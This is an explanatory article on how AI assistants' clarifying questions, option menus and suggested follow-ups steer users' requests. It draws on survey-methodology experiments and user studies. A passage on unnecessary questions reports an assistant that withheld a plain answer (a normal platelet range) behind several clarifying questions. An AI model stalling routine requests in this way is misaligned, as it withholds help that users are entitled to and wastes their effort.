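# How clarifying questions and suggested follow-ups from AI assistants steer what users ask

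## The menus AI assistants show and what counts as steering

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's AI Mode, that answers requests written in ordinary language. Early versions only replied to what the user typed. Current ones often also show ready-made text, such as a question with a few answers to pick from, a short form, or a row of suggested follow-ups. An option menu is any short list of ready-made answers or questions that the user can pick from instead of typing.

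*Conversational Information Seeking*, a survey by Zamani, Trippas and colleagues (2023), explains that researchers on conversational search use the term "mixed initiative" for exchanges in which either side can take the lead at different times. A menu is an easy way to let the software lead. Shape of AI's *Follow up*, a page in a catalogue of design patterns for AI products, recommends well-timed follow-ups because they save computing and spare people a long answer to the wrong question, especially early in a conversation, when the software has little information about the person.

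Survey researchers have long distinguished open questions, which people answer in their own words, from closed questions, which people answer by choosing from a list. Their experiments, which go back decades, show that the two can produce quite different answers. An empty text box is like a very open question, and adding a menu partly closes it. Some professional guidance favours menus. *Follow-up questions* (2025), in Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, advises designers not to make users write free text where predefined choices "can capture the same information more efficiently", though it also recommends keeping the text box within reach. The survey experiments cast doubt on whether a list does capture the same information.

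### Four forms of menu

An assistant asks a clarifying question to find out what the user meant or needs, and may list answers to choose from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes and edits software on a user's behalf), has a tool for this named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when a task has several valid approaches, the model writes one to four questions with two to four options each and stops work until the user replies. If a user wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, the model might ask which platforms to target, or whether to build one cross-platform app or separate native ones.

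When a user chooses an option, the model receives the label it wrote for that option as the user's reply. Anthropic warns developers that the predefined options "won't always cover what users want" and tells them how to add an "Other" choice that accepts free text. In an application that a developer builds on the agent, whether users can give an answer that isn't listed depends partly on whether the developer added that choice.

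Google is testing something similar on ordinary searchers. Its AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with the search results, while AI Mode is a separate, conversational search. On 17 November, *Google tests table-style questions in AI Overviews that lead to AI Mode* (Patel, 2026) described a table of about three questions inside an overview, laid out much like ChatGPT's. After the user picks an answer to each question, a button that opens AI Mode appears below the table. On 30 November, *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style* (Schwartz, 2026) reported multiple-choice questions of this kind in AI Mode itself.

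Google had tried at least two similar formats in September. One spread follow-up questions over several pages with a button to skip them (Schwartz, *Google AI Mode Testing Paginated Responses With Skip Button*, 2026). The other let users select several answers to a question and offered a way to refine the query (Schwartz, *Google AI Mode More Query Expansion Options*, 2026). Patel and Schwartz write for the search trade press and work from screenshots. Neither reports how many people Google included in the November test or what it was measuring, and Google may yet drop the format.

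A pre-selected answer is an option that the software has ticked before the user sees the form, and it stands unless the user changes it. ChatGPT's shopping research feature already asked clarifying questions when OpenAI announced it in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), and most of the shopping forms that Ptacek collected from ChatGPT in October 2026, in *The Form Before the Answer*, arrived with every answer ticked. A user who submits such a form unchanged gives the assistant a full description of a buyer based on answers the software chose, whereas a user who ignores an ordinary clarifying question tells it nothing.

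A suggested follow-up is a ready-made next question that appears after an answer. Perplexity, an AI search engine, shows follow-ups that refer to specific facts in the answer, which Shape of AI presents as a good example. On 3 December, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Follow Up Query Carousel*, pointed out a carousel (a scrollable row) of links inside a Google AI Overview. Each link runs a follow-up query in AI Mode. Schwartz doubts that the carousel is new but calls it rare.

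OpenAI goes further in Codex, its coding agent, by suggesting a single message in the text box, where users would otherwise write their own. Since 9 October 2026, according to OpenAI's release notes (*ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*), this suggestion may appear after Codex responds. Pressing Tab accepts the message, but the user can still edit it and has to send it. The feature is in beta for Pro subscribers and is on by default.

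The closing offer, the simplest of the four, is a sentence at the end of an answer that proposes a next step, such as "Would you like me to compare prices?" It is also the easiest to overlook, because it seems merely polite. A user who replies "yes" is making a request that the model wrote. Companies can make these offers more or less frequent. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, that cut back on teasing phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May it said that the successor model would ask fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

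Real products mix these forms. Cloudscape Design System distinguishes between options shown before an answer, which clarify what the user wants, and up to five options shown after it, which guide the conversation. Google's table combines the two. It contains clarifying questions but appears beneath an overview that has already answered the search, and it ends in a button that starts a new search.

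### What counts as steering

For example, a user writes, "I sleep badly, what should I do?" The assistant gives a general answer and suggests three follow-ups, on medication, habits and medical causes. The suggestions leave out the cost of treatment, night shifts, a new baby, and whether it is safe to drive after a bad night, though the user can still type a question about any of these.

Steering is the difference between what users ask with a menu and what they would have asked without it. If this user was about to type a question about habits and clicks the listed one instead, the menu has saved some typing but has not steered them. If they were about to ask about cost and click on habits, the menu has steered them. It has also steered them if they click on nothing but, after seeing the word "medication", type a question about sleeping pills that they would not otherwise have thought of.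 Measuring steering by counting clicks would wrongly include the first case and miss the last.

The same definition covers clarifying questions, although the comparison is between the requests that the assistant ends up answering. Suppose the assistant first asks whether the user has trouble falling asleep or wakes during the night. A user who sleeps through the night but is tired all day fits neither option, picks waking at night as the nearer one, and gets advice about that. Here, "without the menu" can mean either that the assistant answered straight away or that it asked the same question and left the reply open. The first comparison gives the effect of asking at all, and the second gives the effect of listing the answers. A designer deciding whether to drop the question or only the list needs to distinguish these effects.

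Steering in this sense is separate from persuasion about an answer. The answers behind all three sleep options could be accurate and balanced, with the risks of sleeping pills fairly stated, and the menu would still have affected which subject came up. Conversely, an assistant could push a particular pill to a user who had typed the question about medication unprompted. Checking answers for bias would detect only the second problem. Whoever writes the list, or pays for a place on it in the case of sponsored questions, can therefore influence users without saying anything false. The wording of an option can both steer and persuade. "Which sleeping pill is best for me?" directs the user to a subject and also implies that some pill is suitable.

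The definition depends on what users "would have asked" without the menu, but nobody can observe the same user at the same moment both with and without it. Comparing people who click with people who type does not help much, since they differ to begin with. Those who click may be newer to the subject, in a hurry, or on a phone. The standard remedy is to randomly assign some users to see the options and others to see none, then compare their questions. With enough users, the two groups are alike in nearly everything except the menu, so a difference in their questions larger than chance would produce must come from the menu. A researcher can learn that fewer people asked about cost when the three options were on the screen, but not which of them would have asked about it otherwise.

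### Displacement and narrowing

Steering can add a question without replacing one, as when a user who was about to close the window clicks on medical causes instead. Displacement occurs when users choose a listed question and never ask the one they would otherwise have asked. In the sleep example, a user who had cost in mind clicks on habits, reads the answer, perhaps clicks again, and leaves without asking about cost. If the user asks about cost two turns later, the menu has only delayed the question. Distinguishing delay from displacement requires following the whole conversation, and sometimes the user's next one, because both look like a loss if only the next message is checked.

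Narrowing is steering that reduces the range of questions asked. It can happen to one user or across many users, and either can occur without the other. One user's questions narrow when a conversation that would have moved from habits to cost to night shifts stays on the three listed subjects. Questions narrow across users when people who would have asked many different things ask the same few. For example, a thousand people who sleep badly might each have typed one question of their own. If they are shown the menu and each clicks all three options, each person covers more subjects, but the group goes from a wide range of questions to three.

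Suggestions can also narrow what each person sees while the whole population asks about as many things as ever. An assistant that tailors its suggestions might keep showing one person questions about pills because they once asked about pills, and keep showing another questions about bedtime routines. A designer would have to look at both individual conversations and totals to notice both this pattern and narrowing across the population. The two kinds of narrowing also cause different problems. A person who never gets to the question about cost may choose a treatment they cannot afford. If hardly anyone asks about night shifts, the people who work them are worse off, and a company that reads its logs to learn what users care about may conclude that the subject does not interest them.

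### When steering is welcome

A beginner may not know what to ask. Someone who sleeps eight hours and wakes exhausted may never have heard of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and the subject may come up only because the menu has an option on medical causes. This is steering by the definition, and probably a large amount of it, since without the menu the user would have asked something else or nothing, but most people in that position would be glad of it.

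The research literature treats this kind of help as something a conversational system should provide. Zamani and colleagues adopt Radlinski and Craswell's list of desirable properties for such systems, which includes helping users reveal or discover what they need to know and making the system's abilities and sources known to them. A menu can do both, since a list of possible questions is also a list of things the assistant can handle. But Zamani and colleagues say their survey's focus is closer to traditional search, where the user's need exists before the conversation begins. That describes the user who arrives with a question about cost better than it describes the beginner.

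The same three options can therefore help one person and leave another worse off, and the assistant often cannot tell which of them wrote "I sleep badly". Asking users afterwards whether they liked the suggestions would not be enough to separate the two cases. The beginner with apnoea would say yes with good reason, but the user who came with cost in mind might also say yes, having found the answer on habits useful and forgotten to ask about cost.

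## Whether to ask a clarifying question or answer first

When a request could mean several things, an assistant can answer the most likely meaning and let the user correct it, answer several meanings at once, ask an open question, or ask a question with listed options. If a user asks, "I sleep badly, what should I do?", the assistant might assume the most likely meaning and give general advice on sleep habits. It could instead write a paragraph each for people who can't fall asleep, people who wake at night, and people who sleep through and are still tired. It could also ask, "What is a bad night like for you?", either on its own or with two or three answers to pick from.

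*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used 1,832 real Google questions for which annotators had written down all the possible answers. Of these questions, 58.5% were ambiguous, with an average of three meanings each. An assistant that asked for clarification whenever it found a second meaning would delay its answer to more than half of them. But many of the extra meanings are presumably rare, so the decision to ask should depend on how many users intend each meaning and how badly a wrong guess would affect them.

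### A worked example

Suppose that 70% of the people who type a certain request mean A, 10% mean B and 20% mean C. An answer that matches what the user meant is worth 10 points to them, and a wrong one is worth 2, since it may still contain something useful. Being asked a question subtracts c points for the user's time, effort and any annoyance.

If the assistant answers A at once, the average value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks a question that gets every user to a fitting answer, the value is 10 − c, so asking is better when c is below 2.4. If it asks with a menu that lists only A and B, users who mean C pick whichever looks nearer and get a wrong answer. The value is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − c, or 8.4 − c, so the menu is better than answering at once only when c is below 0.8. Leaving out C reduces the gain from asking, before subtracting c, by two thirds.

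| What the assistant does | Average value | Beats answering A at once if |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A at once | 7.6 | |
| Asks, and every user gets a fitting answer | 10 − c | c is below 2.4 |
| Asks, listing only A and B | 8.4 − c | c is below 0.8 |
| Asks, listing only A and C | 9.2 − c | c is below 1.6 |
| Answers A, B and C in one reply | 10 − r | r is below 2.4 |

In the last row, r is the effort of reading past two answers that don't fit what the user meant. It is small when each answer takes a line and large when each takes a page. The answers also need labels. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) pairs each answer with its interpretation. It gives an example without labels, in which a user gets "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire" with no hint of which interpretation each one fits. The paper concludes that no single format is best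 for all users, applications and models.

The rule behind the table comes from decision theory, and researchers have begun to build it into assistants. The software in *Value of Information* (2026) estimates how much the reply to each possible question would improve its final action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest result. If no result is above zero, it acts without asking. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) use the term expected regret for the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In the example, a 30% chance of losing 8 points gives an expected regret of 2.4, which is the most that any question could be worth. If a wrong answer were worth −40, as it might be for the dose of a drug, expected regret would rise to 15, and a question that distinguished every possible meaning would be worth asking at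 any penalty up to that amount.

People roughly follow the rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 people choose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the customer's taste was unclear, people tended to list all the drinks if the bar had four, but to ask what the customer wanted if it had eight. A second experiment used instructions such as fetching a pot from a kitchen cabinet. People were slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake would have worse consequences, but they were as ready to ask with two cabinets as with three. An assistant that copies human habits will therefore ask whenever it is unsure, without much regard for how unsure it is.

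### What a question costs

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, measured how many questions people will answer. They showed paid online workers a product from Amazon, took it off the screen, and had a program try to find it by asking whether one feature after another was relevant. Users replied yes, no or not sure, and after each reply they saw the sixteen best matches so far. For 53 users, the program used the correct replies even when the users made mistakes, and they answered an average of 11.4 questions per product (median 7). For another 48 users, it used their actual replies, and they answered an average of 21 (median 14).

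These users were paid to find a particular product and could see the results changing as they went, so the four or five seconds a typical question took may make c look smaller than it is. The group with the less accurate program answered almost twice as many questions, and 34% of them gave tiredness as their reason for stopping, compared with 14% of the other group. The averages are a better guide to how long people will persist with a search that isn't working than to how many questions they welcome.

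Users also gave wrong replies. Between 12% and 17% contradicted a product description they had read shortly before. If 15% of users in the worked example replied wrongly and therefore got a wrong answer, even the question that covers every meaning would be worth only 8.8 − c, and the highest acceptable cost would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

Another drawback appears after the answer arrives. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two listed options, and got a recommendation based on their choices. The researchers deliberately made two of the three recommendations violate a stated requirement. For example, a user who needed a lock within a week and preferred to install it themselves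 might be offered a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

Participants who had answered questions wrote a follow-up request on 40% of the recommendations, compared with 54% for the others. Part of this difference is intended, because clarifying questions are meant to reduce requests for a different option on grounds of taste, and participants who had answered them made fewer of those requests (11%, compared with 19%). But they also read for 55 seconds instead of 81, and they accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than a fault elsewhere (43%). They named the planted fault in a request on 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for the others, though that difference could be chance.

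The worked example assigns a wrong answer a value of 2 whether or not the assistant asked a question first. In practice, a wrong answer does less harm if the user notices and objects, and the results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to do so after being asked a clarifying question. Their experiment can't show whether this was because people answered a question or because the recommendation that followed fit them better. It also had no group that answered in their own words, so it can't separate the effect of the menu from the effect of asking.

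Asking better questions reduces users' effort more reliably than capping the number of questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and trained a small language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one 28%. In 456 sessions, 76 people then used the two models to recreate a picture. With the trained model, they got closer to the original while answering fewer questions and spending less time. But when the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked simulated users too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question for every missing detail.

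### Asking without holding up the answer

A search engine can ask a clarifying question without delaying the results. Microsoft's Bing had a clarification pane, a question with up to five clickable answers, above the ordinary search results, so users could ignore it. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) analysed 74.6 million occasions on which Bing showed the pane.

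Clarification panes on ambiguous searches drew only about half as many clicks as panes on searches about one subject with several aspects, even though ambiguity is the standard reason for asking. Zamani and colleagues think this is because one meaning usually dominates and the top results already serve it. The question "What are you trying to do?" got several times the engagement of questions of the form "Which … do you mean?" People clicked more than one answer in 7.3% of interactions, so some were using the pane to explore rather than to clarify what they meant.

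Whether the panes helped is less clear. Dissatisfaction, measured by how often people left a result quickly or rephrased their search, was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used a pane than across Bing as a whole. But the panes may not have caused the difference, because Bing showed them for only some searches and people chose whether to use them. Trained annotators rated only 6.4% of a sample of panes "Good" and 86.5% "Fair". They mostly held back a "Good" rating because they could name a meaning of the search that the pane had left out.

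### Focus or narrowing in health conversations

The fullest comparison of an assistant that asks questions with one that mostly answers them comes from health research. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe the "Wayfinding AI" they developed at Google, which asks users about their circumstances. They interviewed 33 people in three rounds, then ran a trial with 130 others. In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the second round, the assistant buried its questions in long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. For the trial, the researchers therefore put the questions in a left-hand column and the best answer so far in a right-hand one.

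Each of the 130 participants, all in the United States, discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model it was built on. The order was random, and participants didn't know which was which. In the conversations they agreed to share, 88% of the Wayfinding AI's first replies included a clarifying question, compared with 8% of the ordinary model's. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to them, and its questions more relevant. They had no clear preference between the two for ease of use or for exploring a future topic.

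Another Gemini model sorted every user message into one of eleven types, and people using the Wayfinding AI answered the assistant's questions much more often than people using the baseline. Baseline users were more likely to ask for more on something in the reply, change the subject, or stop earlier. Sayres and colleagues show these differences in a flow diagram without percentages, so their size is unclear.

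Users who answer more and change topic less may be concentrating on their problem, or the assistant may be keeping them from asking other things they wanted to ask. Focus seems the better description for people trying to find the cause of a symptom. Their conversations with the Wayfinding AI were longer (5.0 turns versus 3.3), and a doctor taking a history would keep them on the subject in much the same way, so that they don't leave out a symptom such as a fever.

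The case for asking questions is weaker on topics other than symptoms. One user of the baseline asked what the Prevnar vaccine protects against and then whether type 2 diabetes can be reversed. The second question looks like one the person already had in mind, and an assistant that ends every reply with more questions about vaccines makes it harder to raise. On these topics, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were somewhat shorter than with the baseline (3.4 turns against 4.4), though the difference could be due to chance. Answering the assistant's questions also uses up messages, so someone who writes four messages and uses three of them to answer has one left for their own questions.

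The trial can't settle the matter because it didn't measure whether people still had something to ask when they stopped. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, since the two assistants had different layouts. The classifier allowed only one label per message, so a message that answered a question and then raised a new subject would be counted as only one of the two.

*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a clarifying question can narrow the answer itself. It tested an assistant that answers questions about readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn by people with diabetes. The test used 63 ambiguous questions from real users on four people's data, with a program playing the user. One round of clarification made the reported values more accurate for all four people. But for one of them, the assistant became too selective about which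 analysis tools to run and missed some that it needed, apparently because it treated the reply to its question as everything the user wanted.

### Questions that widen

Questions can also lead people to ideas they would not have had otherwise. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to find a new use for a car feature, such as its cameras or sensors. Some worked alone, and others used a plain chatbot. In a one-shot condition, the model rewrote the person's short idea. In suggestion mode, it offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop one of them. Question mode also began with three alternative ideas, based on analogies with other fields, but the model then asked questions to help the user develop an idea themselves.

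Question mode produced clearly more diverse ideas than one-shot rewriting, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Diversity here means how far the text of each idea is from the average of the others in its group. Experts also rated ideas from question mode above those of people working alone. One participant started with using car cameras for video calls, learned from the model that such cameras can see in the dark, and ended with a system for detecting threats.

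Suggestions constrained people in this experiment. Participants who saw them moved closer to the average of the group's starting ideas, while participants in question mode moved further from it. In a sample of conversations that the researchers read closely, most people in suggestion mode added either nothing or a detail or two that the model had already proposed.

The results differed in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented a product costing under £40 for British students. Question mode again produced more diverse ideas than one-shot rewriting, though by a smaller margin, while suggestion mode beat one-shot rewriting by about a standard deviation. Maier and colleagues suspect that inventing a product forces people to think of a real need, so suggestions inspire them instead of replacing their own thinking. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.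 People using the plain chatbot had ideas as diverse as those from question mode in one experiment and more diverse in the other, but their ideas were no better in quality than those of people working alone.

These experiments counted ideas, not requests to an assistant, and the model's questions were meant to develop an idea rather than clarify what someone meant. They also don't compare questions with suggestions cleanly, because question mode contained both. Still, they show that a question that leaves the user something to work out can have the opposite effect from a finished suggestion. In the car experiment, people also found question mode more demanding, rating its mental workload at 60 on a 100-point scale, compared with 41 for one-shot rewriting.

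In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues tested a method closer to the forms that assistants now show. Twelve people from a university community each built two small websites with Gemini, one by typing into an ordinary text box and the other by first answering questions about tone, main features, things to avoid and similar subjects. Each question had ready-made options and an optional box for the user's own words, and the program turned the replies into a prompt. The question method took almost 16 minutes longer on average, and people afterwards typed about 24 fewer words of corrections. Eight of the twelve preferred it, and ten said it made them think harder about what they wanted, but participants rated the resulting sites as no closer to their intentions than the ones they built with the text box.

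Four participants felt restricted by the questions. One said that the questions set the limits of what the site could look like. Three wanted more room for their own ideas, even though every question had a text box under it. An "Other" field, which Anthropic tells developers to add, may therefore not be enough to make people feel free to go beyond the listed options. But one participant said that even unsuitable options helped, because they prompted a better idea. Twelve participants are too few to show how common either reaction is.

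Agarwal and colleagues propose asking open questions about matters such as a site's atmosphere and listing options for concrete features with a limited number of possibilities. In earlier experiments reported in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), people requested one-page documents and answered the model's questions before it wrote them. They tended to prefer these documents to ones written from the request alone, and they valued open, thought-provoking questions more than those that only collected information.

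### Signs that a question was unnecessary

Conversations themselves give better evidence of whether clarifying questions help than users' opinions do. Participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and few found them a burden, but the same people went on to accept more faulty recommendations.

The clearest sign that a clarifying question was unnecessary is that the reply made no difference to the answer. A developer can test this by giving the model each possible reply and comparing the answers it writes. If they don't differ in any way that matters, the user replied for nothing. Another sign is that nearly everyone picks the same option. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. If nine in ten users mean the same thing, a question in the worked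 example is worth at most 0.8, and the assistant would usually do better to assume that meaning, say so, and answer. The developer should first check that people aren't choosing the option merely because of its position in the list.

Repetition is easy to spot in a log. Four of the twelve website builders complained of being asked much the same thing again, and a question about something the user has already stated takes their time without any benefit. A user who ignores the question and retypes the original request, perhaps more sharply, also gives the designer useful feedback. One person interviewed by Sayres and colleagues responded to the assistant's questions by stating her age and sex and telling it to be more specific about what she needed to do.

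Sometimes the assistant had good reason to ask questions but no reason to delay its answer. Another participant typed "Normal acceptable range of platelets" into a version that held back its answers. The first reply gave no range and asked about recent blood tests, symptoms, and any conditions or medication. Over the next few turns, the participant reported a high platelet count and a daily dose of hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers it, so the questions did bring out important information. But the normal range didn't depend on those details, and the assistant could have given it in one line, followed by the questions.

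## Which options to offer, and what happens to those left out

The worked example assumed that users who don't see what they meant on a menu pick the closest option. Survey researchers have tested a similar assumption for decades by asking some people an open question and others the same question with a list of answers. Most people who get a list choose an answer from it, including many who would have answered the open question differently.

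### How a list changes the answers

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken just after the 2008 US presidential election that asked people which one issue mattered most to their vote. Some people answered in their own words. Others heard a list of five issues in random order but could still name a different one. Of those who answered in their own words, 35% named the economy and 43% named something outside the five issues. Of those who heard the list, 58% chose the economy and 8% named something outside it.

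If the two groups were otherwise alike, about four in five of the people with an unlisted issue in mind chose a listed one instead. Some may not have felt they were changing their answer, since a voter worried about a shrinking pension could reasonably choose "the economy". In a survey, that choice loses only some detail. But an assistant treats the chosen option as the request, so the same voter would get an answer about the economy and have to ask again about pensions.

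Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, recounts an experiment in which the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Some people answered in their own words, and others got a list of problems based on open answers to an earlier survey. Just as interviewing began, a long cold spell made people afraid of energy shortages. One in five people who answered in their own words named food and energy shortages, which weren't on the list. Only one person who got the list mentioned them.

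Both groups were living through the same winter, so the people with the list almost certainly knew about the shortages. The researchers had followed standard advice by basing their options on what people had said before, but that works only while people's concerns stay the same. An assistant that bases its menus on past questions, or on what its model learned in training, could miss a new concern in the same way. Its sleep menu might omit a safety warning about a particular pill in the week when many users want to ask about it.

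Schuman and Presser also asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some people chose from a card with five answers, and others answered in their own words. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the results for both groups.

| Answer on the card | Chose it from the card | Said something equivalent in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
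| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat fewer |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Anything else | about 1% | nearly 60% |

The list hardly changed the shares of people who chose pay and security, but the share who chose advancement grew almost tenfold. Many of the unlisted answers were about pleasant work or liking the job, and people with these answers in mind probably chose "accomplishment" as the closest option on the card. The open results suggest that many people simply want work they enjoy, but a designer who saw only the closed results would conclude that most people want important work above all.

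Because the card might have been badly written, Schuman and Presser ran two more experiments with a new list. They based it on the open answers while keeping the distinctions their theory needed, but it still covered only 58% of what people said in their own words. The form of the question also changed the apparent differences between groups. In the first experiment, men chose pay and advancement from the card more often than women did, but the open answers showed no such difference. A company that studies which options different users click could likewise find differences that don't appear in what those users type.

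The open answers weren't necessarily right. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that when an open question and a well-made closed one give different results, the closed one sometimes classifies people more accurately. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) gives an example from a 1986 study by Schuman and Scott that could support either form. Many people chose the invention of the computer as an important social change when it was on the list, but few mentioned it unprompted. Those who chose it may have done so only because it was listed, or the list may have reminded them of something they did consider important.

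Schuman and Scott warned that neither open nor closed questions give the true ranking of what people think matters. An open question favours whatever comes to mind quickly, and a closed one favours whatever is on the list. In a 2008 book quoted by Good Authority, a political science website, Schuman criticised the belief that "answers come entirely from respondents". Similarly, what users type to an assistant without a menu is the right baseline for measuring steering, but it isn't a perfect record of what they need.

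### Why people stay on the list

One explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in conversation assume each contribution is relevant and as informative as it needs to be. Martin applies this to surveys. If a questioner lists some answers, people infer that at least one is true and that the questioner wants an answer of that kind, so they seldom volunteer anything else, even when it seems an obvious choice. A user who sees options on medication, habits and medical causes might similarly conclude that the assistant has picked out the relevant subjects, or that it can't help with cost.

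People also respond to the particular wording of the options. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33% chose domestic policy while 52% chose the war on terrorism. The war was part of foreign policy, so logically no more people should have chosen it than chose foreign policy. People may likewise click "medical causes" less often than "sleep apnoea", even if they would want to read about apnoea.

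A second explanation is presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted whether the sentence is true or false. "My insomnia is getting worse" and "My insomnia isn't getting worse" both take for granted that the speaker has insomnia. Questions also contain presuppositions, and people tend to accept them when they answer. Martin cites an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed people films of accidents and asked some of them "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others "Did you see the broken headlight?" The second group said yes more often, whether or not the film showed a broken headlight.

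A question with listed answers usually implies that one of them is true and that the person is able to choose. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of people gave an opinion on proposed laws that few, if any, of them could have heard of. The figure fell to 10% or less when "no opinion" was an explicit choice. A coding agent that asks whether to build one cross-platform app or separate native ones may likewise get answers from people who don't know the difference, and it would then treat a guess as a technical decision.

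Numerical options affect people's sense of what is normal. Researchers asked people how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. Others had a scale that ran from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. People with the higher scale reported watching more. Martin suggests that many took the middle of the scale as the average and placed themselves relative to it.

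In the original experiments, Schwarz et al. found that the scale affected more than the reported hours. People given the lower scale also thought that others watched less. In one experiment they rated television as more important in their own lives, and in another they were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities. An assistant that asks "How many hours do you sleep?" and offers ranges as answers could lead people to compare themselves with others in the same way. A person who sleeps six hours would fall in the top range if the options ran from "under 3" to "6 or more", but in the bottom range if they ran from "6 or less" to "over 9". The second set of options might well worry them enough to ask about sleeping pills.

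The way a question is asked can also change the facts people report. Kalton and Schuman describe a comparison of ways to ask about family income by telephone. One version asked whether income was above $5,000, then above higher and higher amounts until the person said no. Another started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. The share reporting $15,000 or more was 37.5% with the first version and 63.7% with the second. Few people know their family's exact income without looking it up, and shoppers are probably no more certain of their budget for a mattress. The price ranges in a shopping form may therefore influence the budget they are meant to measure.

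The remaining explanation is that seeing some members of a category makes the others harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-set cueing. Martin gives the example of a survey question about crimes involving weapons. If the question mentions a knife, people become less likely to think of poison or a bomb, and so perhaps less likely to remember a crime that involved one. Recalling one event can also block others, because people keep returning to the event they already mentioned.

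Researchers saw a large effect of this kind when they redesigned the US survey of crime victims. They tested several sets of opening questions, including one with more reminders of street crime and another with more about activities around the home. Both sets produced the same overall crime rate, but people who got the street reminders reported more street crimes and many more incidents involving strangers. The totals alone would not have shown this difference. A test of two menus could likewise miss a change in what users ask about if it measured only how many questions they asked.

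Examples can steer people even when they write their own answer. The 1980 US census listed "English" first among the examples for its ancestry question. When the 1990 census left it out, about 17 million fewer people reported English ancestry. Reports of German, Cajun and French-Canadian ancestry, which were newly listed or more prominent, rose sharply. This wasn't a randomised experiment, but people's ancestry can't have changed that much in ten years. Martin suggests that people may write in the first listed ancestry that applies to them, so impaired memory need not be the cause. Sample questions next to an AI assistant's empty text box can likewise affect what people type, even if designers regard the box as fully open.

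### What an "Other" field repairs

Adding an "Other" field may not make up for a missing option, since several of the experiments already had something like it. In the 2008 poll, people could name an issue outside the five, but only 8% did. In the energy experiment, people could volunteer an answer, but only one person mentioned the shortages.

*Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* (Schwarz, 1988) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people how many times they had eaten dinner in a restaurant over three months. People who were asked a single general question reported an average of 20.5 visits, while those asked separately about six kinds of restaurant, such as Chinese, Italian and fast food, reported an average of 26.0. Naming the kinds helped people remember more visits, but Schwarz warns that people tend to leave out visits to any kind not listed, even if a final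 question asks about "other" restaurants.

To use an "Other" field, users must notice that none of the options fits, still have their own answer in mind, and believe that the assistant wants it. The voter who sees a pension as part of "the economy" doesn't notice a gap, and the crime victim who has forgotten an incident has nothing to enter. The field also doesn't help people who don't know the answer. They need an option like "not sure", which reduced the number of made-up opinions about unfamiliar laws.

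The listed answers may influence even what people write in the "Other" field. Pew Research Center puts open questions near the beginning of a survey because people who have already seen closed questions on the same topic are much more likely to mention ideas from them. An "Other" field usually comes directly below the listed answers. A designer who reads the entries to find missing options will therefore learn about the omissions that users noticed, and will probably underestimate the rest.

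The worked example gives a rough idea of how much an "Other" field adds. A menu that listed only A and B had a value of 8.4 − c, compared with 10 − c for a question that gets every user to a fitting answer. If the menu also had an "Other" field, and users who meant C used it as often as people with unlisted issues did in the 2008 poll, or about one time in five, its value would rise to about 8.7 − c. That may be too low, because a visible text field should get more use than an "other" answer in a poll where people have to interrupt the interviewer's list. If four in five used the field, the value would be about 9.7 − c, and leaving C off the list would hardly matter.

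### Where lists do better

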